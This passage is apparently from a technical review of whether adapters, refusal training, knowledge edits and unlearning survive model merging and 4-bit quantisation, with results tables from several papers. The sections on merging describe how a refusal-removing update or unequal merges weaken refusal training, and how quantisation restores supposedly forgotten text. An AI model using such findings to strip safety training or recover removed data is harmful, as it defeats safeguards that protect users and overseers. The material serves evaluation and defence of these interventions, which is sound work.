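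If rounding erases a weight change during training, the research model's test scores already reflect that loss. But when rounding erases the change at export, the scores come from a model that had the change, and the final artifact doesn't have it. Keeping an fp32 copy of the weights doesn't prevent the loss at export, because the export rounds the weights anyway. In October 2026, the serving software SGLang changed an automatic setting for diffusion models so that an adapter stays unmerged when merging would round its update away.

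### Adapters trained on a 4-bit base

Many people train adapters on a base that is already in 4 bits, usually with a method called QLoRA. The program expands the 4-bit codes to 16 bits for the arithmetic and adds the output of a 16-bit adapter. Afterwards there are three ways to package the result:

| What users run | Memory for the weights | Does it match what was trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter beside the 4-bit base | 4-bit base plus a small adapter | Yes, if the serving program does the same arithmetic |
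| Sum stored in 16 bits | Nearly four times as much | Almost, apart from the 16-bit rounding |
| Sum requantised to 4 bits | Same as the 4-bit base | No, because the quantiser chooses the codes again |

Merging a QLoRA adapter in 16-bit precision has to start from the expanded 4-bit weights. *QA-LoRA* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) notes that a QLoRA adapter makes up for some of the accuracy its base model lost in quantisation. Adding the adapter to the original bf16 weights would correct for quantisation error that those weights don't have, and the merged model would differ from the one that was trained.

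Requantising is tempting because it gives a single small file. But as with bf16, the base weights already lie on the grid, and this grid is much coarser. (Quantising full-precision weights for the first time, for example after unlearning, is a different case because those weights start between grid values.)

The NVFP4 block described earlier has a largest weight of 0.06 and stored values at least 0.005 apart. If an adapter adds 0.001 to every weight, each weight is still closest to its old value. The largest weight is now 0.061, which would need a scale 1.7% larger, but adjacent 8-bit scales are 6–12% apart, so the quantiser will normally round to the old scale. The requantised block is then identical to the block in the base model, without the adapter's change.

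### What requantising costs

*Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models, two in NVFP4 and two in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 weights shares a scale that must be a power of two. The tasks were classifying bank customers' questions (Banking77), news stories (AGNews) and general requests (CLINC150), and turning questions into database queries (Spider).

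Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy of the base model, the model with its adapter unmerged, and the model after merging and requantising by rounding to the nearest value. The middle figure is the merged score plus the reported accuracy loss.

| Model | Banking77 | AGNews | CLINC150 | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | 49.2 → 93.0 → 55.6 | 76.3 → 93.7 → 80.4 | 60.1 → 97.7 → 68.4 | 62.4 → 70.4 → 60.7 |
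| Qwen3-30B, NVFP4 | 69.6 → 92.8 → 69.5 | 80.8 → 93.9 → 82.8 | 81.0 → 97.5 → 83.5 | 71.3 → 73.9 → 70.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | 73.9 → 91.7 → 90.9 | 74.0 → 92.5 → 89.9 | 67.5 → 96.9 → 94.3 | 71.3 → 72.5 → 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | 60.6 → 96.0 → 94.0 | 33.6 → 90.4 → 86.8 | 66.0 → 99.0 → 98.2 | 40.4 → 71.6 → 72.2 |

The NVFP4 models lost most of the gain from the adapters, keeping between none and about a quarter of it on the three classification tasks. The merged NVFP4 Qwen model scored 69.5% on Banking77, while its base scored 69.6%. On the same tasks, the MXFP4 models kept 86–98% of the gain.

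The table doesn't show that MXFP4 is the safer format, because the formats were tested on different models. When Li and colleagues tried to separate the causes, they found that the rounding rule, not the grid, predicted the loss. Most of the results come from a single training run, and Spider scores can differ by almost 2 points between identical runs. That variation is far too small to explain the losses of 11 to 37 points on the NVFP4 sorting tasks.

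A quantiser that reproduces the weights more accurately can erase more of a merged adapter. One common type searches for the scale that gives the smallest squared error between the weights it receives and the weights it stores. If the adapter is small enough, the base weights are the stored weights with the smallest error, so the adapter's change is lost. Li and colleagues checked 140,000 blocks and found this in 99.4% of them.

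The results on gpt-oss-120B fit this explanation. On AGNews, rounding to nearest lowered the score by 2.6 points, while searching for the smallest error lowered it by 16.8 points to 75.6%, close to the base model's 74.0%. On Banking77, the losses were 0.8 and 17.3 points, respectively.

Rounding to nearest did better on gpt-oss because of its rule for choosing scales. If the largest weight in an MXFP4 block is already at the top of the block's range, any increase requires a slightly larger scale. Scales are powers of two and the rule rounds them up, so the scale doubles and the quantiser rounds the whole block again. The adapter caused this in 30.2% of blocks. When Li and colleagues applied the merge only to those blocks, accuracy was 89.6%, almost the same as the full merge's 89.4%. Applying it only to the other blocks gave 74.7%, compared with 74.6% for the base model.

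The changes in those blocks were often much larger than the adapter's update and almost at right angles to it, but their component along the update was strong enough to preserve the behaviour. Choosing the quantiser with the smallest weight error would have ruled out the one that kept the adapter's effect.

GPTQ also kept most of the effect. It corrects for earlier rounding errors as it goes, so it doesn't simply round each weight to the nearest stored value. In one run on Llama's Banking77 task, the unmerged adapter scored 94.0%. Rounding to nearest and AWQ both gave 55.1%, while GPTQ gave 91.5%, keeping 94% of the adapter's gain over the base model. On gpt-oss, running GPTQ with the same scales that had erased the adapter raised the AGNews score from 75.6% to 92.1%.

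### Making the merge exact

Another approach is to train only changes that the 4-bit format can store exactly.

Xu and colleagues do this for integer formats that give each group of weights a scale α and an offset β. A weight with the code q has the value αq + β. Adding the same amount c to every weight in the group gives

αq + (β + c),

so the codes stay the same and only the offset changes. An ordinary adapter adds a different amount to each weight, and no single offset can reproduce that.

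QA-LoRA therefore allows only one amount per group for each output of the layer. If the group's inputs are x₁, x₂ and so on, its contribution to that output becomes

Σxᵢ(wᵢ + c) = Σxᵢwᵢ + cΣxᵢ.

The adapter only needs the sum of the inputs in each group, so a layer with 4,096 inputs in groups of 32 gives it 128 values instead of 4,096. After training, the merge adds each c to the matching offset, and nothing has to be requantised. The offsets need enough precision to hold the change, or rounding would again lose part of it.

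The restriction makes the adapter less flexible, but Xu and colleagues found little sign that this lowered its scores. On LLaMA models, QA-LoRA matched unmerged QLoRA on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It beat QLoRA that had been merged and requantised, and the margin was wider at lower bit widths.

NVFP4 and MXFP4 have no offset to adjust, so Li and colleagues freeze the 4-bit codes and train a low-rank change to the scales. Changing a block's scale multiplies all the block's weights by the same factor. For example, raising the scale from 0.010 to 0.011 turns a weight of 0.02 into 0.022 and −0.04 into −0.044, and leaves a zero at zero.

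The stored format allows only certain scale values, so Scale-QLoRA rounds the scales to those values at every training step. Merging then writes only the scales used in training, so the merged weights exactly equal the trained ones. Without that rounding during training, merging lowered the score by 27.5 points in one test. The adapter also has to be merged into the format it was trained for. When Li and colleagues merged adapters trained for NVFP4's scales onto MXFP4's, scores fell by 13.0 points on Banking77 and 8.2 on AGNews.

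Li and colleagues compared Scale-QLoRA with an adapter trained through the rounding of the weights themselves. Merging changed the accuracy of either method by at most 0.2 points in all 16 combinations of model and task. They claim no accuracy advantage for their own method. Training can still be unreliable when the merge is exact, as two Scale-QLoRA runs of DeepSeek on Spider scored 70.2% and 51.8%.

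The two methods differ more if another tool quantises the result again. An adapter trained through weight rounding depends on a particular rounding rule. Different tools' versions of rounding to nearest changed its accuracy by about a percentage point. Rounding every value towards zero reduced its accuracy to almost 0%, but Li and colleagues created that case themselves rather than finding it in use.

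### Choosing a remedy

Someone with a finished adapter can ship it unmerged or store the merged weights at higher precision. Training through the rounding or using a merge-exact method would require training again.

An adapter shipped unmerged stays in the form most people test, and several adapters can share one copy of the base model. However, leaving the adapter unmerged makes the model slower. In a single test by Li and colleagues, reading the prompt took 5.6% longer and generating text 24% longer.

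An unmerged adapter can also lose strength while it runs. If the serving program rounds the base layer's output to bf16 before adding the adapter's contribution, a small contribution can disappear just as a small weight change does. Near 2.5, for example, bf16 values are 0.0156 apart, so adding 0.005 has no effect. Sandha and colleagues found that the adapter in a smaller Nemotron model worked at only 0.4–0.5 of its intended strength. In another case, vLLM ignored 80 of an adapter's 232 parts without reporting an error.

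Storing the merged weights in fp32 avoids nearly all of the rounding loss but doubles the size of a bf16 file. Files in fp16 are the same size as in bf16, and fp16 values near 0.02 are about 0.000015 apart, eight times closer together than in bf16. But fp16 has a narrower range, and very small weights lose precision. Neither format helps if the serving program converts the weights back to bf16 when it loads them. For a 4-bit base model, storing the merged weights in either format also loses most of the memory savings.

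For storing a finished adapter in 4 bits, GPTQ gave the best results of the quantisers that Li and colleagues tried. It needs calibration text, and in a mixture-of-experts model that text may not activate every expert enough.

Stochastic rounding is another option for merging a finished adapter. It rounds each merged weight up or down at random, with odds that preserve the update on average. An update of 0.00005 to a weight near 0.02 would have about a 41% chance of moving it by a full step. Every export would then contain different weights and need its own test. Sandha and colleagues mention this option but didn't compare it with their method.

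Training through the rounding works with ordinary formats and serving programs, but the trainer has to know the final format and the serving program's arithmetic in advance. Each further format needs another training run. The method also takes more computation, because it rounds every adapted weight at every step. Li and colleagues measured 3.9 times as much computation per step as training only the scales on Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 times as much on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

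The merge-exact methods avoid that drawback and produce a standard 4-bit file, but they need special training code and limit the adapter to changes that a group's offset or scale can express. Their guarantee of an exact merge holds only in the original file format, because converting to another format quantises the weights again.

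## Combining the modified model with other models

Public model hubs hold tens of thousands of merged models, which nobody trained in their final form. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi et al., 2026) describes how people make them by combining the weights of separately fine-tuned models, which needs no training data and almost no computation. If one of those fine-tuned models carries an intervention, the intervention's effect has to survive both the other models' weight changes and the rounding of the combined weights when they are stored.

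### A weighted sum of updates

Fine-tuning a base model produces an update τ, the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. Model merging adds several updates to one base:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁f(τ₁) + λ₂f(τ₂) + …

The coefficient λ scales each update, and f is the operation the method applies to the updates before adding them. Task arithmetic adds them unchanged. TIES drops the small entries and, where updates disagree in sign, keeps only the entries with the dominant sign. DARE drops entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Averaging two models gives each update a coefficient of one half.

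An update's effect can shrink when it is added to another update. For example, suppose a model's refusal score is u × v, where u is a weight in an early layer and v is a weight in a later one, and the model refuses when the score is at least 1. A refusal update adds 1.0 to u. A separately trained coding update subtracts 0.4 from both u and v.

| Version | u | v | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
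| Base | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Refusal update alone | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| Coding update alone | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Both updates, half strength each | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Coding update at half strength, no refusal update | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Halving the refusal update alone would lower the score from 1.5 to 1.0, which is just enough for the model to refuse. The coding update's opposite change to u lowers the score to 0.8, and the smaller v lowers it further to 0.64, so the merged model no longer refuses. Raising both coefficients to 1 only increases the score to 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66. TIES would discard the coding update's change to u but keep its change to v, which at full strength gives 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, still too low.

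In real models, too, combining changes can have effects that you wouldn't predict from each change alone. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied blocks of MLP weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training, and found that copying more blocks sometimes lowered the refusal rate.

The merging coefficient alone can determine whether an intervention appears to work. *FIRM* (2026) merges unlearning updates into Llama-3-8B and scores how closely the model's answers match the material it should forget. The unmodified model scored 50.57. The merged model scored 45.38 at a coefficient of 0.3, 4.57 at 1.0 and zero at 1.6. Another merging method reached zero at 0.2, and at 0.7 it reduced the model's general knowledge to about the level of guessing. A coefficient that works for one method can therefore have too little effect with another, or damage the model.

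### Checking the adapters first

Some merges go wrong because one of the adapters was unsuitable from the start. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes two checks for adapters from public hubs. The adapter's configuration file must name the exact base model in use, and the norm of the adapter's whole update must exceed 1.0.

Two adapters listed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed. One had a norm of 0.02 and almost no effect. The other had been trained on Llama-3 and had a norm of 46. Aharon and colleagues then sampled 80 adapters from hub searches for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and only 6 passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 specified a different base model and 11 had a norm near zero. Many of those 41 may work well on the base model they specify, so the failure rate describes the risk of picking an adapter by search, not the share of adapters that are broken.

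Unsuitable adapters can make merging look more harmful than it is. Aharon and colleagues measured interference as the loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after adding four adapters at full strength. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 61.5% with four adapters that had passed the audit, and to 49.1% when the two that had failed replaced two of them. The failed adapters therefore inflated the measured interference by 12.4 percentage points on the full test, compared with the figure of about 10 in the paper's abstract.

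Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from the Llama-3 adapter. Adding it to the four sound adapters lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the near-zero one lowered it to 61.2%. Aharon and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatched base. But the Llama-3 adapter's update was also almost three times as large as the largest sound one, and the experiment didn't include merging it into its proper base for comparison, so the update's size or the adapter's training data may have contributed. Comparing outputs on ten short prompts didn't reveal the problem, because the adapter shifted next-token probabilities no more than some sound adapters did.

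The norm threshold suited this set of candidates but isn't a general rule. The Nemotron coding adapter described earlier had an update norm of about 0.12 and would fail the threshold, although the model released with that adapter improved on its base model.

The adapters' individual effects could account for the remaining 9.2-point loss, without any interference between them. Applied alone, the maths and general-language adapters each lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 5 points, the coding adapter lowered it by about 2, and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, slightly more than the merged model lost. Without scores for each adapter alone, a tester could easily blame the merge for damage that the adapters do by themselves.

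### Refusal, edited facts and unlearning

Few controlled studies retest an intervention after the modified model is merged with an independently trained one. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse harmful prompts and another to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm. They merged the two models at equal weight using four methods, including SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.

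| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harm graded correctly | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.7% | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| Refusal parent | 88.0% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| Grading parent | 0.8% | 77.0% | 100.0% |
| Linear average | 81.1% | 12.7% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 81.2% | 12.9% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 0.6% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3% | 0.8% | 72.9% |

Every merged model kept the refusal behaviour but lost the ability to grade. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, and the merged models scored lower, so they probably often failed to give a grade at all.

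The two updates hardly opposed each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. But the refusal update, trained on about 262,000 examples, was four to five times larger in every layer than the grading update, trained on 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues therefore retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples. Before merging, it refused 77.0% of harmful prompts. The linear merge now refused 58.8%. The DARE-TIES merge, which had preserved refusal best before, refused 29.2%, about as often as the base model. Grading still didn't recover in the linear, SLERP or TIES merges, so the difference in size explains only part of the result. The retrained refusal model also refused less often than the original one before merging, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

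Merging a new skill into a base model can weaken its refusal training, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues made 120 merges from three base models, adding either a maths adapter or an update that removes refusals, and gave each merged model the same 400 harmful prompts. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 20% of the prompts, Llama-3.1-8B to 17% and Mistral-7B to 48%. The maths adapter never raised the rate on Qwen or Llama, while the refusal-removing update raised it to as much as 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama. On Mistral, both updates raised it, to between 51% and 65%. The choice of merging method changed these rates by at most 3.5 percentage points.

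Ma and colleagues found that most of the maths adapter's apparent safety improvement in Qwen and Llama came from the way their judges scored copyright prompts. They also found that good results on fixed prompts didn't predict resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. Refusal rates also need to be read alongside an ability score, because a badly damaged model can look safe by answering nothing. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that some simple merges refused to discuss basic medical triage.

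For edited facts, the nearest evidence comes from merging an edited model with its unedited original. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* to restore other abilities that editing had damaged. The merge scales down the edit's weight changes and removes the smaller ones. Edit success fell from 99.82% to 96.95% on one set of facts and from 99.06% to 84.02% on a set of counterfactuals. This measures the effect of diluting the edit, since the original model adds no changes of its own.

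*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) shows that a further update can undo edits, though it trained the new adapter on the edited model instead of merging in an existing one. In the worst case, on Llama 2 with 1,000 edits, edit success fell from 93.23% to 50.45%.

The unlearning papers mostly use merging as part of the unlearning method. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merges two unlearned models with complementary strengths, and *FIRM* combines several unlearning updates. These papers merge only models or updates intended for unlearning, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when someone later merges an unlearned model with an ordinary coding or chat model.

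### Which updates survive

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, define an update's mergeability as its average score on its own task after merging with randomly chosen sets of other updates. They took multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong and trained a separate adapter for each, using Wikipedia text about the subject. They merged each of the 639 adapters that corrected the answer with 50 others at a time and counted how often the answer stayed correct.

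Corrections survived more often when the base model already gave the right answer nearly as high a probability as its top answer. A second experiment used 81 adapters for Mistral-7B, each at least 99% accurate on its own task. Here too, adapters lost less accuracy in merging when the base model already did fairly well on their task.

The size of the update predicted mergeability poorly, with a correlation of only 0.10 for the single-fact adapters. In the Mistral experiment, the least mergeable group had the largest updates on average, the opposite of what happened with the large refusal update on Gemma. Size may matter mainly when one parent's update is much larger than the other's.

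Rahamim and colleagues conclude that whether an update survives merging depends mostly on the update itself, not on what it is merged with. Adapters that had survived every random merge kept nearly the same accuracy whichever group their new partners came from. However, this test covered only the most robust adapters, and the partners were also single-fact adapters. Merging with an unrelated fine-tune of the whole model could have a different effect.

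The mergeability score also doesn't subtract how often the merged model would be right without the adapter. If the base model nearly answers a question correctly, it needs only a small change to get it right, and 50 other adapters might make that change by accident.

Many interventions push a model away from what it knows or tends to do, so they may be among the more fragile changes. The larger loss for counterfactual facts in Fu and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

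### Internal traces of a behaviour

Finding a behaviour's internal traces in a merged model doesn't show that the behaviour survived. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with its maths and coding versions. They compared benchmark scores with the linguistic information that simple classifiers could extract from the last layer's activations.

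The merged models' benchmark scores mostly fell between those of their parents, and sometimes below both. Yet their activations could contain more information about word and sentence structure than either parent's. Sigrist and Waldis found that the models' rankings on benchmarks correlated only weakly with their rankings on tests of the information in their activations. The strongest correlations, for word and sentence structure, ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. The study covers one model family and only the last layer.

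Choudhary and colleagues similarly found that their merged models still relied on 49–65% of the attention heads that the grading parent needed, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. In the same way, a classifier might still detect harmful prompts in a merged model's activations after the model has stopped refusing them.

### Quantising the merged model

Quantising a merged model adds a second deviation from the parent that carried the intervention. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *E-PMQ*, separate the two for each layer. With inputs X, parent weights Wᵢ, merged weights Wₘ and quantised weights Q,

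QX − WᵢX = (QX − WₘX) + (WₘX − WᵢX).

The first bracket is the change from quantising and the second is the change from merging. The two changes can reinforce each other or partly cancel. GPTQ is designed to reduce only the first, because its target is the merged model. Even a perfect quantiser would therefore leave any damage from the merge in place.

In one experiment, eight separately fine-tuned CLIP image classifiers averaged 90.3% on their own tasks. Merging them with task arithmetic lowered the average to 68.0%, and quantising the merged model to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered it further to 65.0%. A tester who compared the merged model only before and after quantising would detect just 3.0 points of the total 25.3-point drop.

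Wang and colleagues' own method uses the parent models' outputs as targets during rounding and penalises weights that move too far from their merged values. It raised the 4-bit score to 73.6%, higher than the unquantised merge's score. They tested image classifiers and FLAN-T5-base, a small text model, so it is still unknown how large either deviation would be in a chat model with an intervention.

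### The minimum comparison

To learn whether an intervention survived, a tester needs scores for each parent alone, the merged model, and the same merge without the intervention. The simplest way to build that last model is to replace the modified parent with its version from before the intervention, keeping the method and coefficients the same. The retained effect is then

(merged − merged without the intervention) ÷ (modified parent − same parent before the intervention).

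In the invented refusal example, this gives (0.64 − 0.24) ÷ (1.50 − 0.50), or 40%. Using the base model's 0.50 in place of 0.24 would give 14%, because it would count the coding update's effect as a loss of the refusal update's effect. But the merged model still scores below the level at which it would refuse, so the tester has to report the model's behaviour as well as the ratio.

Choudhary and colleagues' experiment includes all of these models except the last, a merge of the grading parent with the base. The grading parent alone refused 0.8% of harmful prompts, so merging it with the base would probably produce a refusal rate below the base model's 28.7%. If so, comparing the full merge with the base understates the refusal update's contribution.

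*A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind for models that process images and text. It removes one of 20 unlearning adapters, merges the other 19 and tests every subject again. If accuracy recovers on the removed adapter's subject, that adapter was contributing to the forgetting in the full merge. If it doesn't, the other adapters were already suppressing the subject, and the low score after merging all 20 is not evidence that the removed adapter's effect survived.

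## Quantising a model after unlearning or factual editing

A model can pass an unlearning test at full precision but output the forgotten text again after quantisation. In one experiment in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the unlearned model kept 13% of its original knowledge at full precision and about 89% after 4-bit quantisation.

### Forgotten text that returns

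The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark. One had been fine-tuned on BBC news articles, and the other on the Harry Potter novels and pages from a fan wiki. Zhang and colleagues tried to make the first model forget some of the articles and the second forget the novels, without losing the rest.

Zhang and colleagues used two basic unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the text as a rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model. Either method can ruin the model's performance on other material, so they also combined each with one of two safeguards. These were continued training on the material to keep and a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that material.

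To measure verbatim recall, they gave each model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the original text. They then quantised the models by rounding each weight to the nearest available value and repeated the test. The retained effects below are calculated from their scores.

| Model | News: full precision → 4-bit | Retained effect | Novels: full precision → 4-bit | Retained effect |
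|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | | 99.8 → 85.3 | |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 16% | 0.0 → 17.9 | 68% |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 14.1 → 33.8 | 1% | 13.0 → 75.6 | 11% |
| NPO, continued training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 2% | 0.4 → 66.0 | 19% |
| NPO, penalty | 16.6 → 34.1 | under 1% | 12.4 → 70.9 | 16% |
| Trained without the text | 20.8 → 18.5 | | 14.3 → 13.6 | |

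The 13% and 89% figures are for gradient ascent with the penalty, on the novels. The 13% is a full-precision score of 13.0 relative to the full-precision original's 99.8, while the 89% is a 4-bit score of 75.6 relative to the 4-bit original's 85.3. The 89% would be 76% if it were also measured against the full-precision original. Another table in the paper gives this method a full-precision score of 23.8 instead of 13.0, with the same 4-bit score. The retained effect is 11–13% whichever full-precision score is used.

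On the news articles, the unlearned model scored 33.8 and the 4-bit original scored 34.2, so almost none of the unlearning had survived. Comparing 33.8 with the full-precision original's 58.4 would suggest that more than half of it had.

On the novels, gradient ascent with continued training retained much more of its effect after quantisation than the other methods did, but only in the test of verbatim recall. It kept 68% of its effect on that test and about 5% of its effect on questions about the books. Across all eight combinations of method and text, the retained effect on questions was between 3% and 17%.

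Quantisation also undid much of the damage that unlearning caused. In seven of the eight combinations, the unlearned model scored higher in 4 bits than at full precision on questions about the material it was meant to keep. Quantising the original models lowered the same score, so an unlearned model that improves when quantised may be reverting to the original.

Rounding to 8 bits left the forgetting almost intact, with none of the eight verbatim scores moving by more than 1.2 points. At 4 bits, the better quantisers GPTQ and AWQ didn't help. They gave verbatim scores of 24.8 to 33.7 on the news articles, about the same as rounding to nearest. GPTQ had preserved most of an adapter's effect in Li and colleagues' tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that it failed here because its general calibration text doesn't represent the material a model should forget.

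The problem also appeared with other methods and another benchmark, to varying degrees. RMU, which disrupts internal representations, cut verbatim recall of the novels to 14.2, and quantisation brought it back to 50.5. The original model scored 76.4 on the RWKU benchmark's questions about famous people. Quantisation raised the score from 27.6 to 49.3 after unlearning with gradient ascent, but only from 36.1 to 42.7 after unlearning with NPO.

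### Why rounding can undo a small change

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small weight changes. Unlearning benchmarks typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in Llama-3-8B's original training, and the safeguards limit the changes further. Most weights therefore round to the same quantised value in the original and unlearned models. Since the original model still retains the text after quantisation, the nearly identical quantised version of the unlearned model should retain it too.

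They illustrate this with a grid for weights of up to 200. The 4-bit step is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. They conclude that a change must exceed 12.5 to have any effect in 4 bits, or 0.78 in 8 bits. That is true only for a weight that starts exactly on a grid value, such as 0 or 25. A weight of 12 needs to rise by just over 0.5 to become 25, while a weight of −12 could rise by 24 and still become 0.

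Before unlearning, full-precision weights can lie anywhere between grid values, unlike the already rounded weights in an adapter merge. Suppose the grid step is 0.01 and unlearning adds 0.001 to every weight. A weight of 0.0120 becomes 0.0130, and both round to 0.01. But a weight of 0.0145 becomes 0.0155, which is past the midpoint at 0.015, so it rounds to 0.02 instead of 0.01.

Suppose an update shifts each weight by 0.001 and the quantisation step is 0.01. If the weights are evenly spread, about a tenth of them cross a rounding midpoint and move by a whole step, so the average change is still 0.001. For any update smaller than a full step, the share of weights that round to a different value is the size of the update divided by the step. This share rises steadily with the size of the update, with no threshold at half a step, where about half of the weights change.

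So rounding preserves the update on average, but it turns many small changes into a few larger, noisy ones. In this example, the stored change has about 3.2 times the norm of the original update. Most of that is noise, which partly cancels when a layer adds up thousands of products. How much of the behaviour survives depends on how large the consistent part of the change is relative to the remaining noise.

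This suggests a second explanation for the recovery. Quantising the unlearned model shifts each weight by up to 0.005, five times the size of the update. The original model still outputs the memorised text after quantisation, so errors of that size don't erase it. The suppression may be easier to disrupt if it depends on the combined effect of many small changes. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish this explanation from theirs.

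Zhang and colleagues' starting models show that a low learning rate doesn't guarantee that rounding will erase a change. MUSE's developers had trained the second model on the novels in five passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate that Zhang's team used to unlearn them. The model retained that knowledge after quantisation. Its 4-bit version scored 85.3 before unlearning, compared with 13.6 for a 4-bit model trained without the novels. Learning the novels may still have moved the weights further than unlearning them did, because the training data also included the wiki pages.

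### Is half a step a threshold?

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, claim that quantisation nullifies weight updates smaller than half a step. They tested gradient ascent with continued training on MUSE's news articles, using Llama-2-7B. Unlearning left 83% of the weights exactly as they were, and the average change over all weights was about 0.00003. They then compared the codes of the original and unlearned models:

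| Precision | Grid step, one grid for the whole model | Weights with the same code | Same code, one grid per tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.000065 | 87.19% | 83.44% |
| 8-bit | 0.0167 | 99.19% | 99.00% |
| 4-bit | 0.268 | 100.00% | 99.94% |

The overlap is very high, but the 8-bit figures show that a weight can change code without moving half a step. Half of the 8-bit step is about 0.0084 and the average change is 0.00003, so at most 0.36% of the weights can have moved that far. Yet 0.81% changed code, so over half of the code changes came from smaller updates. If the weights were evenly spread, only about 0.18% would have changed code, which suggests that many of the weights that moved had started close to a boundary between codes.

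The 100% overlap in 4 bits is also higher than it would be in a practical file, because it comes from using a single grid for the whole model. That grid has to cover the largest weight anywhere in the model, so its step is more than four times the largest weight in the NVFP4 block described earlier. Practical 4-bit formats give small blocks their own scales, so most steps are much smaller. With a step of 0.01, an average update of 0.00003 would change the codes of about 0.3% of evenly spread weights, or roughly 20 million in a model of this size.

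The behavioural results also show that quantisation removed most of the unlearning, but not all of it. The original model scored 42.2 on verbatim recall at 16 bits and 36.2 at 4 bits, while the unlearned model scored 0.0 and 24.4. If quantisation had removed the whole effect, the unlearned model's 4-bit score should have been close to 36.2. Instead, the model kept 28% of the effect on verbatim recall and 12% of the effect on questions. Although the threshold is not supported, the practical warning is still valid because most of the effect was lost.

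Mishra and Mehreen's remedy is a training penalty that applies whenever one of the unlearned model's logits on a text to forget is within 0.5 of the original model's. They argue that separating the logits by this much forces the weights across the boundaries of the quantisation grid. But a logit is the sum of thousands of products, so it can change a lot even if no single weight does. For example, if 4,096 inputs all equal 1, raising every weight by about 0.00012 raises the logit by 0.5.

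Their results don't support the claim that the method preserves forgetting in 4 bits. Of the ten combinations of settings they tried on the news articles, only one ended with a lower 4-bit verbatim score than the same method without the penalty (24.2 against 24.4). The setting they praise scored 35.0 in 4 bits, close to the original model's 36.2. On a second dataset of tweets, the unlearned models scored worse on the forgetting measure than the original model, so there was no forgetting for the penalty to preserve.

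### When forgetting survives

Larger weight changes can survive 4-bit rounding. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call SURE, which raises the learning rate tenfold and changes only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the text to forget. For gradient ascent with the penalty, SURE reduced the 4-bit verbatim score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. The full-precision score was 16.6, so quantisation barely affected the score.

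SURE was less successful at removing knowledge of the novels' content. With NPO and the penalty, the unlearned 4-bit model mostly stopped reciting the novels (its verbatim score was 16.1), but it answered questions about them as well as the 4-bit original did (36.9 against 36.8).

The larger changes also did more damage. On questions about the material to keep, gradient ascent with the penalty scored 35.5 in 4 bits when SURE was added, compared with 51.3 without it. With continued training instead of the penalty, accuracy on the TruthfulQA test fell from 35.1% to 0.2% at full precision. Zhang and colleagues describe SURE as highly sensitive to its settings. The results for SURE, like those for QUAIL, come from the team that designed the method.

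Heavier unlearning can also stop quantisation from restoring the forgotten knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B and ran up to 100 successive unlearning requests. They report that quantisation failed to restore the knowledge once a model had lost its performance on both the material to forget and the material to keep. They weren't promoting an unlearning method designed to withstand quantisation.

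But a model may still hold the knowledge even if quantisation doesn't bring it back. Xu and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning could restore many of these collapsed models. They reason that fine-tuning can repair the disrupted representations, whereas quantisation changes the weights too little to do so.

Damaging a model's general abilities doesn't reliably stop quantisation from restoring unlearned material either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, NPO without a safeguard reduced the news model's scores to zero on verbatim recall and on questions about both the material to forget and the material to keep. Quantising the model to 4 bits raised verbatim recall to 16.2 and the score on the material to keep to 27.9. On the novels, RMU reduced both question scores to zero, and they also recovered at 4 bits. With gradient ascent without a safeguard, the scores stayed at zero. Zhang and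 colleagues' models collapsed after a single unlearning run, while Xu and colleagues' continual tests applied many, which may have changed the weights more.
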